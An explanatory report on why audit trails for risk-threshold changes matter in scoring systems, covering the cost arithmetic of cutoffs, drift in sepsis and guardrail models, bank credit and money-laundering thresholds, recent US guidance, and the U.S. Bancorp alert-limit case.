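# Audit trails for changes to risk thresholds in deployed AI decision systems

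## Risk thresholds and the record of a change

In many automated systems, a model scores a case, such as a loan application, a hospital patient or a social media post. Software compares the score with a preset value, called a risk threshold or cutoff, to determine whether the bank grants the loan, a nurse gets an alert or the post stays up. Operators can change the threshold at any time, usually by editing one number in a configuration file or on an administrator's screen. An audit trail for such changes is a complete, ordered and protected record of what each setting was, when it changed, who changed it, on whose authority and why.

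A risk threshold sets the balance between missing real harm and flagging people who did nothing wrong. Operators can change it without changing the model, and doing so shifts the burden between the people harmed by missed cases and the people wrongly flagged. If someone harmed by the system asks a year later which threshold applied to them and who chose it, the operator can answer only from records made at the time.

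Thresholds are one kind of tolerance parameter, a setting that fixes how much error or harm a system may accept. Others include a limit on the size of a trade and a cap on the number of alerts a team receives in a day. The arithmetic is clearest for a threshold on a score.

### From a score to an action

OpenAI offers developers a free classifier that takes text or images and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, such as violence or harassment. Its guide, *Moderation*, suggests using the results to filter content, route a request for review or intervene with the account behind it. The guide also tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. A developer who wants a custom rule therefore has to pick a cutoff. One score can be used with several cutoffs. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration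 for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives an example from computer security in which a system blocks at the cutoff that flags 0.1% of harmless items, alerts at the 1% cutoff and escalates at the 10% cutoff.

Any cutoff on an imperfect score produces two kinds of error. A false positive, or false alarm, is a case on which the system acted without good cause. A false negative, or miss, is a case that warranted action but on which it failed to act. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which the system acts, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases on which it doesn't. The two rates together define the operating point, which depends on the model, the threshold and the population.

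*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With the alert threshold at 25, the model caught 62% of the sepsis cases and correctly issued no alert for 87.6% of the other patients. Because patients without sepsis were far more numerous, this operating point still produced six false alerts for every true one.

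The same risk threshold can produce different error rates at different health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product, across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients, so both the model and the population differed. An auditor therefore can't infer the error rates from a record that reads "threshold: 25" unless it also names the model version and the patient population.

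Calibration also matters before any arithmetic. A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so about 5 in 100 cases scored 0.05 turn out to be harmful. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write this as P(Y = 1 | s(x)) = s(x), where s(x) is the score and Y = 1 marks a true case. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank cases correctly. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The ranking of patients stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer is now told that his risk is 4%, and he declines the biopsy.

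### The price inside a threshold

If a score is calibrated, the best cutoff depends only on how bad the two kinds of error are. The standard reference is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions have zero cost.

Take one case with probability p of being harmful. If the system acts, that is a mistake only when the case is harmless, so acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. If the system holds back, that is a mistake only when the case is harmful, so holding back costs p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice whenever (1 − p) × C_FP is no larger than p × C_FN. Collect the terms in p and the condition becomes p ≥ t, where

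t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The costs need not be money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness, and points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because the rare fraud would cost so much. The threshold can also be above one half. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) follows the same steps for donated kidneys, with a cost of 1 for wrongly keeping an organ in the standard allocation sequence and a cost of β for wrongly routing it out of sequence. The threshold is then 1/(1 + β). If β is 0.5, the organ stays in sequence only when the estimated probability is at least two-thirds.

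The formula also runs backwards, and for an auditor that is the more useful direction. Given a threshold t, the ratio C_FN / C_FP must equal

(1 − t) / t

A risk threshold implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an engineer who sets a cutoff of 0.05 on a calibrated score treats a miss as 19 times worse than a false alarm. Both may never have thought of the threshold as a ratio. Leaving a default in place is also a choice. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad.

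A threshold read this way gives only the ratio of the two costs, not their size. An operator facing costs of $1 and $19 and another facing $1,000 and $19,000 should both choose 5%. The reading also depends on calibration, which real scores often lack. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, a 2025 comparison of two ways to judge such models, notes that both set the threshold as if calibration were perfect, an assumption it calls unlikely to hold. According to Flores and colleagues, however, the score has to be right only around the cutoff, meaning that cases above it really are riskier than t and cases below it really are safer. An operator who moves the cutoff therefore has to check calibration again at the new one.

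Many systems add a middle band in which a person decides. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the two edges of that band from costs, on the generous assumption that reviewers make no mistakes. If one review costs C_man, leaving a case alone is better than reviewing it when p is below C_man / C_FN, and acting automatically is better than reviewing it when p is above 1 − C_man / C_FP. With a false alarm costing 1, a miss costing 19 and a review costing 0.5, people would handle everything between 2.6% and 50%. The band narrows as reviews become more expensive, and at a review cost of 0.95 it closes at 5%, the single threshold from the formula above. A staffing decision can therefore justify changing both thresholds, even if nobody's view of the harm has changed.

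### An invented example

Suppose a platform uses a calibrated score to screen 100,000 cases a month, of which 2,000 are harmful. The operator then raises the threshold from 3% to 5%.

| | Threshold 3% | Threshold 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 11,600 | 6,500 |
| Harmful cases caught | 1,800 | 1,600 |
| Misses | 200 | 400 |
| False alarms | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| Implied weight of a miss | about 32 | 19 |

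Misses double and false alarms halve. The edit affects the 5,100 cases that score between 3% and 5%. Of these, 200 (3.9%) are harmful, which is about the rate a calibrated score should give in that range.

The operator accepted 200 more misses in exchange for 4,900 fewer false alarms, or 24.5 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. The change was therefore an improvement only if a miss is less than 24.5 times as bad as a false alarm. It is a net loss under the old weight of 32, which makes the extra misses as bad as roughly 6,500 false alarms, but a net gain under the new weight of 19, which makes them as bad as 3,800.

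A log entry reading "0.03 → 0.05" could reflect several different reasons for the change. The operator may have reconsidered how much a miss matters, or somebody may have concluded that 3% had always been a mistake. Or the review team may have been unable to get through 11,600 flags a month but just about able to manage 6,500, in which case the platform doubled its misses to fit a staffing budget. All of these reasons might be defensible, but a reader of the log cannot tell which one applied unless the person who made the change wrote it down.

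### Three ways tolerance can change

In the example, somebody edited the threshold. The amount of harm a system lets through can also change while the threshold stays the same, if the model or the population changes, or if the operator changes what happens to a case that crosses it.

Updating a model can change the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied a common kind of safety filter for language models. The filter is a probe, a small classifier that scores the language model's internal activations and flags a prompt when the score reaches a threshold. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, froze both the probe and the threshold, and swapped in updated versions of the language model. They tested 16 public updates, two of them also on a second dataset,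 for a total of 18 comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 comparisons and fell to half or less in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. Checking the threshold would not have revealed these changes, because its value was still the one the deployer had originally approved.

The usual quality check, AUROC, would not have helped much either. It measures the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it depends on ranking and ignores the threshold. An update that raises all scores by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but pushes harmless prompts over the threshold. In Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons, AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. The results varied a good deal between their two batches of updates, with 8 of 9 comparisons doubling in one and 2 of 9 in the other, so an operator has to measure the effect of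 a given update rather than assume it will do damage.

Developers who use another company's model may not control when it changes. OpenAI says in its guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation scores, and that custom policies built on those scores "may need recalibration over time". When the company launched the current model, Kivlichan wrote in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that scores would be significantly more consistent across future versions, which suggests that shifts will be smaller but will still happen. A rule such as "block above 0.8" can therefore become stricter or looser without any edit in the developer's own systems.

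A change in the population can also make a threshold wrong when no one has edited it. In the invented example, suppose the threshold stays at 5% but harmful cases double to 4,000 out of 100,000, while harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. The error rates stay the same, so the system still misses 20% of harmful cases, but that is now 800 a month instead of 400. The scores are also too low now. Elkan proved a rule for correcting a probability after the base rate changes, and by that rule a case scored 5% now has a 9.7% chance of being harmful. The implied weight of a miss has therefore dropped from 19 to about 9. If the operator still thinks 19 is the right weight, the 5% threshold is no longer correct.

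*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2020, with the alert threshold held at 6. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker after hospitals cancelled elective surgery, but the study did not measure accuracy. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them.

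The effect of a cutoff defined as a rank can drift as outcomes in the population change. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients on their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days, and several of its offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the original formula to patient records from 2016 to 2020. The share of flagged patients who went on to be hospitalised or die fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and they estimated 18,288 more false positives. This is partly because a percentile cutoff flags a tenth of patients every year, while the share of all patients who were hospitalised or died had fallen from 3.8% to 3.0%.

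The remaining item is what happens when a score crosses the threshold. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares two risk models that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs for families. One scores allegations of child maltreatment. Above a certain score the county must take the case forward, and a supervisor who disagrees has to go through a separate process to override the system, which means departing from its output in a single case. The other model identifies families for early support, which they can decline. A false positive from the first model can contribute to separating a family without cause, while one from the second leads to an offer of help the family did not need. If a county began using a score from the voluntary programme for mandatory investigations, each false positive would do far more harm even if the threshold stayed the same.

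American courts routinely change consequences of this kind. Many use the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, a set of scores meant to inform pretrial release decisions. A local matrix links the scores to conditions of release, which range from reporting by phone to curfews and electronic monitoring, according to Advancing Pretrial's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix*. *Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Review July 2017 to March 2022* notes that each jurisdiction develops and modifies its own matrix. Advancing Pretrial's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework* also lets local policy teams add or remove decision points, change which professional makes a decision, and choose whether the PSA informs it. A team could change one cell of the matrix from monthly phone calls to an ankle monitor without changing the PSA or its scores.

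Suppose a flag that used to send a case to a reviewer now suspends the account automatically. A wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a needless review, and a miss is still 19 times as bad as a needless review. The best threshold rises from 5% to 4 / (4 + 19), or about 17%. An operator who leaves it at 5% will suspend many people whose risk is too low to justify it.

A log of edits to the threshold catches only the first of these changes, because software writes an entry when someone saves a new value in a particular field. A model update goes through a different system, often at a different company, and a shift in the population goes through none. The consequence of a flag may be defined in workflow software, a procedure manual or a contract. Even a perfect log of the field would have recorded neither the COVID-19 alerts nor Shire and Kim's fifteen-fold rise.

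Such a log can also mislead in the opposite direction, by showing a change in tolerance when an edit has restored the earlier one. Shire and Kim made this kind of repair after an update by choosing a new threshold on stored harmless prompts, which brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first batch. Berlin's solution is to refit a translation layer at every release, so that a translated score of 0.5 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The threshold that people see then keeps its meaning even when the raw threshold changes. This method doesn't keep the miss rate steady, and estimating a 0.1% false-positive rate to within a quarter of its value requires about 64,000 harmless examples.

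The record should therefore track the operating point and the consequence as well as the threshold value. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* calls for part of this in medical testing. It recommends reassessing a system's performance after retraining the model, changing a threshold or modifying how inputs feed into the model.

### Two logs and three questions

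Organisations that claim to log everything often mean that they log decisions. A decision log has one entry per case, with the time, the score and the result, while a change log has one entry per change to a setting. The platform in the example would add 100,000 entries a month to its decision log and perhaps two a year to its change log.

The log of decisions and the log of threshold changes cannot replace each other. If a harmful case scoring 4% gets through in March and the victim complains in September, the log of decisions shows the score and that the case was not flagged. An investigator can infer that the threshold was above 4% at that moment, but not who set it or when. The log of changes shows who raised the threshold from 3% to 5% and when, but contains nothing about the victim. To connect the logs, each decision needs a pointer to the settings in force. *AI Governance Control Stack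 for Operational Stability* (2026) proposes storing the model version and the policy configuration version with each decision as the system makes it.

In practice, the relevant records are scattered. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) calls this the "Fragmented Trace Problem": machine-learning tools log what the model did, governance frameworks prescribe what to record but not in what format, and nothing ensures that the two are combined when a decision is made. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a fictional bank trying to find out why its mortgage chatbot gave a customer bad advice. The evidence is spread across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes a single tamper-evident ledger that records both technical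 events, such as a configuration change, and human decisions, such as an approval or a waiver.

Ojewale and colleagues say that the ledger need not preserve "every low-level knob", only the configuration that materially shapes behaviour. A threshold should count as material, even though it looks like a low-level knob, given the effect of two percentage points on the invented platform. General guidance can easily miss threshold changes. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* calls for records of who changed what, when and why, but a cutoff edited a year after launch does not clearly fall under any item on its list, which runs from dataset versions to deployment decisions.

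Anyone looking into a past change, in a bank or a police force or an AI company, needs answers to the same three questions.

The test of a change record, the entry for one change, is whether it gives the reason and the expected effect on errors or only the new value. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that government agencies keep a change log for their AI systems that courts and auditors can consult, including changes to data sources and to the processing before and after the model. Such a log would capture much of what an edit log misses.

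The record of a change to a risk threshold should show who authorised it, meaning who approved it with the right to do so and the ability to refuse. A name in a log may identify only the engineer who entered the new value. Many organisations rely on separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes a change cannot also approve it. The order of events also matters, and a shared ledger lets an auditor check whether the approval came before or after the change.

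Reconstructing a past decision means establishing which settings governed it and working out what other settings would have produced. The second part is harder. To replay March at the old 3% threshold, an investigator needs the scores of the cases that the system let through, which an operator who keeps only flagged cases has discarded. With those scores, the investigator can count exactly how many more cases the old threshold would have flagged, which is 5,100. Nobody reviewed those cases, so the figure of 200 harmful ones would be an estimate from the scores, and only as good as their calibration in March. Even a complete trail would not establish why things went wrong. Ojewale and colleagues say of their own proposal that a ledger can prove that one event followed another, but not that the first caused the second.

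## Banks: credit-score cutoffs and money-laundering alert limits

Lenders have used credit-score cutoffs for decades, and banks use similar thresholds to choose which transactions to investigate for money laundering. US bank supervisors have written guidance on both, but they replaced or withdrew much of it in April 2026.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of an examination manual that dates from 2007, explains that a bank willing to accept higher losses can grow by lowering its cutoff, the score below which it will not lend.

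### What 20 points do

A high credit score means low risk, so a lender that lowers its cutoff approves riskier applicants. Most scores only rank applicants by risk. To estimate how many applicants with a given score will default, a lender needs an odds chart, which shows how many past borrowers with that score defaulted.

Take an invented scorecard on which every 20 points double the odds of repayment, with odds of 30 to 1 at a score of 660. The odds at any score s are then

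30 × 2^((s − 660) / 20)

and the expected default rate is 1 / (1 + odds).

| Score | Odds of repayment | Expected default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 120 to 1 | 0.8% |
| 680 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 660 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% |
| 640 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% |
| 620 | 7.5 to 1 | 11.8% |

If the bank lowers its cutoff from 660 to 640, the expected default rate among applicants who only just qualify rises from 3.2% to 6.3%. Any cutoff implies a ratio between the loss on a default and the profit on a good loan, and this change lowers that ratio from about 30 to about 15.

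The default rate for the whole portfolio changes much less. Suppose the bank has 10,000 borrowers who score 660 or more and expects 100 of them to default. Lowering the cutoff to 640 adds another 1,000 borrowers, spread evenly between 640 and 660, of whom about 46 will default. The overall default rate rises from 1.0% to 1.3%, which a committee could easily attribute to the economy.

The losses also appear late. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told examiners in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) that a new borrower's creditworthiness may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months. By then the bank may have changed its marketing or entered a new region, and whoever moved the cutoff may have left. Without a dated record of the change, nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the new cutoff.

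The OCC also described how risk can rise at a fixed cutoff. In its example, a score of 200 meant 60 good accounts for every bad one when the developers built the model, but later meant only 30. The model still ranked applicants correctly, so the OCC would still have considered it valid. If the odds halved on the invented scorecard, applicants at the cutoff would be as risky as if the bank had lowered it by 20 points. The bank would have to raise the cutoff from 660 to 680 to restore the original odds there. The OCC called moving the cutoff the easiest way to hold losses at a target.

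A cutoff can combine more than one score. The OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, an examiners' booklet from April 2021, gives the example of a bank that accepts a delinquency rate of about 6%. With a cutoff of 200 on its own score, the bank lends to 1,500 of 2,500 people, and 5.7% of those borrowers fall behind. If it also uses a credit bureau's score, it can reject some people who pass its own cutoff but have weak bureau scores, and replace them with people who fail its cutoff but have strong ones. Delinquency drops to 5.1% on the same number of loans. The cutoff is then a stepped line across a 25-cell grid of the two scores, and reconstructing an old decision requires the whole grid.

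### Overrides and the chronology log

Staff can also depart from the cutoff one applicant at a time. By 1997 the OCC's examiners had found banks doing this too often, and the agency asked banks to measure the share of applicants above the cutoff whom they refused (the high-side override rate) and the share below it whom they approved (the low-side override rate). The OCC also wanted each bank to set a maximum override rate, sort its overrides by reason, and specify who could override a score and in what circumstances.

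Some banks sent everyone with a credit score from 190 to 210 to an analyst and left that group out of the override count. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended counting overrides from 210. Under the banks' method, a manager could have cut the reported override rate by widening the range of scores sent to analysts.

If underwriters override a credit-score cutoff often enough, they have in effect changed it without recording the change. For example, if the software's cutoff is 660 but underwriters approve most applicants who score between 640 and 660, the bank's effective cutoff is 640.

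Overrides also show a lender whether some applicants below the cutoff repay, which it can hardly learn any other way. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and the FDIC notes that lending to them merely to improve a model would cost too much. The OCC therefore suggested in 2021 that banks compare their low-side overrides (applicants approved despite scoring below the cutoff) with the lowest-scoring group above it. If the borrowers below the cutoff repay just as well, the cutoff may be too high. The comparison is rough because underwriters choose which low scorers to approve, presumably the ones who look safest.

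The OCC's 1997 guidance recommended that banks keep a "portfolio chronology log", a record of events that might affect lending, because banks could use it to identify changes of strategy that had altered a model's performance. This was the closest thing to a change log in the guidance, and many banks did not keep one. The OCC's 2021 booklet included cutoff changes among the events to record by date, along with marketing campaigns and shifts in the economy. Analysts need such a log to judge a model fairly, and a date and a description are enough for that purpose. The OCC did not ask banks to record who had approved a new cutoff or why.

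### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three federal supervisors issued joint guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7, which had covered the subject since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), published the same day, rescinded the agency's own versions of both, along with the 1997 guidance and its appendix. This also withdrew the advice on override rates and cutoff bands.

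The agencies write that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply. Under a footnote, they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In a two-sentence passage on documentation, the Federal Reserve and its partners say that it supports continuity and helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. They don't list what an entry should contain. They suggest that a bank consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model whose performance has declined, and they include the frequency of changes among the factors that determine how often to validate it. Their most direct advice on recording changes is that sound practice includes documenting and justifying the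 adjustments a bank makes when it customises a model it has bought.

The agencies give more guidance on independent challenge. They describe "effective challenge" as critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to stay objective and have the standing to get something changed. A colleague who approves a new cutoff just to meet a manager's deadline would fail at least two of these requirements. The agencies also want banks to check whether a model still performs as products, clients and markets change. Such checks would detect a halving of the odds like the one in the OCC's example.

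The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning. A bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. SR 26-2 therefore has no provisions written for the settings of an AI agent that reads a lender's applications and recommends refusals. The OCC said in April that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

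### Whether a cutoff is part of the model

SR 26-2 does not discuss credit cutoffs, so whether it covers them depends on its definition of a model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define a model as a complex method or system that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". They exclude simple arithmetic, and they exclude deterministic rule-based processes only where no such theory underpins "their design or use".

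The software that produces a credit score is a model because the score is a quantitative estimate. The instruction "refuse below 660" is a deterministic rule because it always turns the same score into the same decision. If a bank picked 660 from an odds chart, it used statistics to design the rule, so the exclusion for deterministic rules does not apply. The rule is still not a model, because it produces no estimate of its own.

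On the best reading, choosing a cutoff is part of using a model, though the cutoff itself is not a model. The agencies cover the use of models as well as their construction. They define model risk to include harm from decisions that rely on a model's output, and they warn that a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. Someone who wanted fuller coverage could argue that the score and the cutoff together form a single "system". A bank that wanted less coverage could defensibly read the text as letting it class every cutoff edit as lending policy, keep the edit out of the model inventory and skip model review.

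Under this wording, the less analysis went into a threshold, the stronger the case for treating it as a plain rule outside the guidance. For example, a cutoff that a statistician derived from repayment data is harder to exclude than one a manager picked because the team could handle only so many cases.

The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), an examiners' booklet from July, repeats a passage from an older booklet on retail lending. The passage calls for management at the appropriate level to approve the criteria for automatic loan decisions, and for "a clear audit trail" to document the approval process. An approval cutoff is one of those criteria. It is unclear whether the audit trail should cover approval of the criteria or approval of the loans, because the surrounding text uses "approval process" for the loans. That month, the OCC's website also still carried its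 2021 credit card booklet, which contains the chronology log, although the booklet refers examiners to guidance that the agency had rescinded in April.

### Duties that bind lenders

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse a consumer. Saying that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score is not enough, and the lender must name what lowered the score, such as high card balances. This helps the applicant more than a score alone would. But someone who scored 650 and applied the week after the lender raised its cutoff from 640 to 660 would be told about their card balances and not about the change that led to the refusal.

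Regulation B also requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. Bad loans from a lower cutoff can take 24 months to appear, so the files may be close to disposal when someone first has a reason to open them. Both duties apply to individual applications, so a lender can meet them without keeping a dated history of its cutoffs.

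The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, none of which concerns record retention or reasons for refusal. However, one of them weakens a motive for keeping good records by removing the regulation's support for disparate-impact liability. Under this legal theory, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it harms a protected group much more than others, unless it serves a business need that a fairer rule could not meet. While the regulation supported the theory, lenders had good reason to measure how a new cutoff would affect different groups and to record why they needed the change. State law may still give them that reason.

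EU law regulates changes more tightly, but the changes it covers are to the credit-risk models that some banks develop to calculate how much capital they must hold. A bank needs its supervisor's permission before it makes a material change to one of these models, and must notify the supervisor of lesser changes. A European Commission delegated regulation from 2014, since amended, sets out how to classify the changes. The classification depends partly on how far a change would reduce the bank's measured risk, so the bank has to work out the effect before it knows whether it needs permission. The same approach would suit a lending cutoff. Under the current rules, though, a bank that lowers its cutoff without changing how it estimates risk would probably not need permission.

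### What Earnest must keep

The most detailed record-keeping terms for lending thresholds come from a settlement between the Massachusetts attorney general and Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. The attorney general announced the settlement on 10 July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), and the terms are in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies the allegations and admitted nothing.

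Several of the allegations concern records. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation. According to the state, underwriters overrode the models' approval and pricing recommendations at their own discretion until 2018 and had no practice of recording the overrides. One manual adjustment could move an applicant across the approval threshold. Another policy required the compliance officer to receive a written certification for every new underwriting criterion, but the state alleges that the officer never received one.

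The state also objected to the reasons Earnest gave for refusals. Employees had to pick them from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the factors the models used, so when the real reason was missing, they picked another. A compulsory field on a form for threshold changes will likewise produce false entries from people who are trying to comply if it has the wrong options.

The settlement requires Earnest to keep an inventory of its underwriting models that includes the parameters of each model in active use and the dates of that use. Earnest must also keep an inventory of what the agreement calls knockout rules, which automatically decline applicants. For each rule, it must list the features considered, the threshold for each feature and the periods when the rule was in use. A named steward is responsible for this second inventory. A score cutoff that triggers an automatic refusal fits the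 definition of a knockout rule, so the settlement covers a kind of setting that a bank could keep outside SR 26-2.

For each application, Earnest must also keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction and the outcome. It must keep documentation of its underwriting decisions for four years, nearly twice the period in Regulation B. Together with the dated thresholds, these records would let an investigator find out which rule caused a refusal in 2026 and who would have passed under an earlier threshold.

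The terms are weaker on authorisation. Earnest must hold its staff accountable for documenting "all decision making" when they develop new models, but that wording doesn't clearly cover later edits to an existing threshold. The knockout inventory doesn't have to record who changed a value, who approved the change or why. The attorney general can demand the underlying data and will receive annual reports for three years after Earnest's first report, so an outsider can at least check that the inventory exists.

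### U.S. Bancorp: alert limits set by staffing

A bank that sets its money-laundering alert threshold too high saves money, because its investigators have fewer alerts to review and the crimes it misses mostly hurt other people. The mistake won't show up as a loss in the bank's accounts, as a careless credit-score cutoff would, so records of changes matter more for money-laundering thresholds.

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In February 2018 U.S. Bancorp, the parent of the country's fifth-largest bank, entered a deferred prosecution agreement over its failure to do so and accepted the Justice Department's statement of facts as true. The Federal Reserve (2018) reported a forfeiture of $528 million and further penalties of $75 million from the OCC and $185 million from FinCEN. The case also covered the bank's failure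 to report a payday lender's payments, so the alert limits account for only part of these sums, but FinCEN (2018) listed the limits first among its reasons for finding the bank's programme inadequate.

U.S. Bank began using SearchSpace, a commercial monitoring program, in 2004. Every month, one of the program's tools scored each transaction by how unusual it was for that customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank had the tool produce a fixed number of alerts instead of choosing a score at which to investigate. The effective threshold was the lowest score that produced an alert. Under such a quota, an increase in suspicious activity raises the effective threshold without anyone changing a setting.

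The bank cut the monthly quota from 1,500 alerts in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although it had grown. A "tuning committee" made these decisions and kept no minutes of its meetings on this tool. Project memoranda recorded a reason, typically that investigators should concentrate on the Queries, a second set of tools that searched for specific warning signs and found more. But the bank had only 22 Queries, and it capped the six that usually produced the most alerts. The minutes of the Query meetings contain no reason for those caps. In June 2013 a report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, some possibly duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

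U.S. Bank employees acknowledged in internal papers as early as 2005 that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and called this a risk for the bank. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period and 32 in 2012, when it had more than $340 billion in assets. When employees proposed a database of subpoenas that would have generated 340 alerts a month, the head of the anti-money-laundering team replied that it was not practical until the bank had staff to handle the alerts.

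U.S. Bank had good evidence of the suspicious activity it was missing. A bank can check its alert threshold by investigating a few alerts from just below it and counting how many warrant a report, whereas a lender can't easily find out how refused applicants would have behaved. U.S. Bank had done this check for several Queries since at least 2007. In December 2009, the same manager sent the chief compliance officer a memo asking to discuss more staff. It said that 17 of 47 such alerts had led to reports and gave the rate as 26%, though the correct figure is 36%. The request went unanswered, and a second memo followed in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators.

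The results were worse by November 2011, when the rate for the four Queries under test had averaged between 30% and 80% over the previous year. At 80%, five more investigations would have produced four more reports. Leaving those alerts alone makes sense only if missing a report is no worse than doing one and a quarter more investigations, and it seems unlikely that anyone at the bank would defend that judgment in writing. Committee members wanted to lower the thresholds but lacked the staff to work the extra alerts, so in about April 2012 the bank stopped testing instead.

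The minutes of that decision justify it with a pretext, that a "majority" of the customers in question would eventually cross the threshold and come up for review anyway. The employee who came up with this argument admitted to the person who wrote the minutes that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed. The writer left out the real reason partly because he knew the OCC could ask for the minutes and would disapprove.

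The OCC's examiner had repeatedly warned officials against basing the bank's monitoring on the size of its staff. In reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the OCC documents showing monthly alert targets and the results of below-threshold tests. But officials did not disclose that staffing determined the limits, even when the OCC asked how the bank managed its alerts. In 2013, two newly hired compliance officers drafted a presentation for the chief executive that described the limits as manipulation of the system's output. The former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the programme, removed the references to the limits.

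Independent review might have exposed the problem sooner. The OCC had recommended in 2008 that the bank have SearchSpace independently validated, but as late as 2013 the employee who ran the system was writing the validation himself. He was asking a colleague to acknowledge having read it, with the assurance that the colleague was "not making any representation that you are validating anything". A change log would have shown two names for that review, although only one person was doing the validation.

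In February 2013, after a new head of the anti-money-laundering team ordered an end to the quota on the scoring tool, staff replaced the fixed limit with score thresholds, as industry practice called for. But they chose the thresholds to reproduce the old total. Monthly alerts then ranged from 380 to 610, averaging about 500, and the bank did no further tuning to risk. Almost any log would have recorded this edit as a proper threshold replacing a quota. To see that the bank's tolerance had stayed the same, a reviewer would have needed a record of the expected number of alerts before and after the change. The caps on Queries remained until 2014, when a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence of the limits and began asking about them.

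Under a 2015 order from the OCC, the bank reanalyzed transactions from the six months before it fixed its monitoring. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more suspicious activity reports, which covered $719 million in transactions. That is about one report for every 11 alerts, far below the rates the bank had found just under its thresholds. Both findings can be right because the earlier tests sampled the most suspicious of the neglected alerts on four Queries, while the later review covered many more alerts, including less suspicious ones, and added money transfers by non-customers. Tests just below a threshold can therefore show that the threshold is too high without showing how many cases the bank has missed in total.

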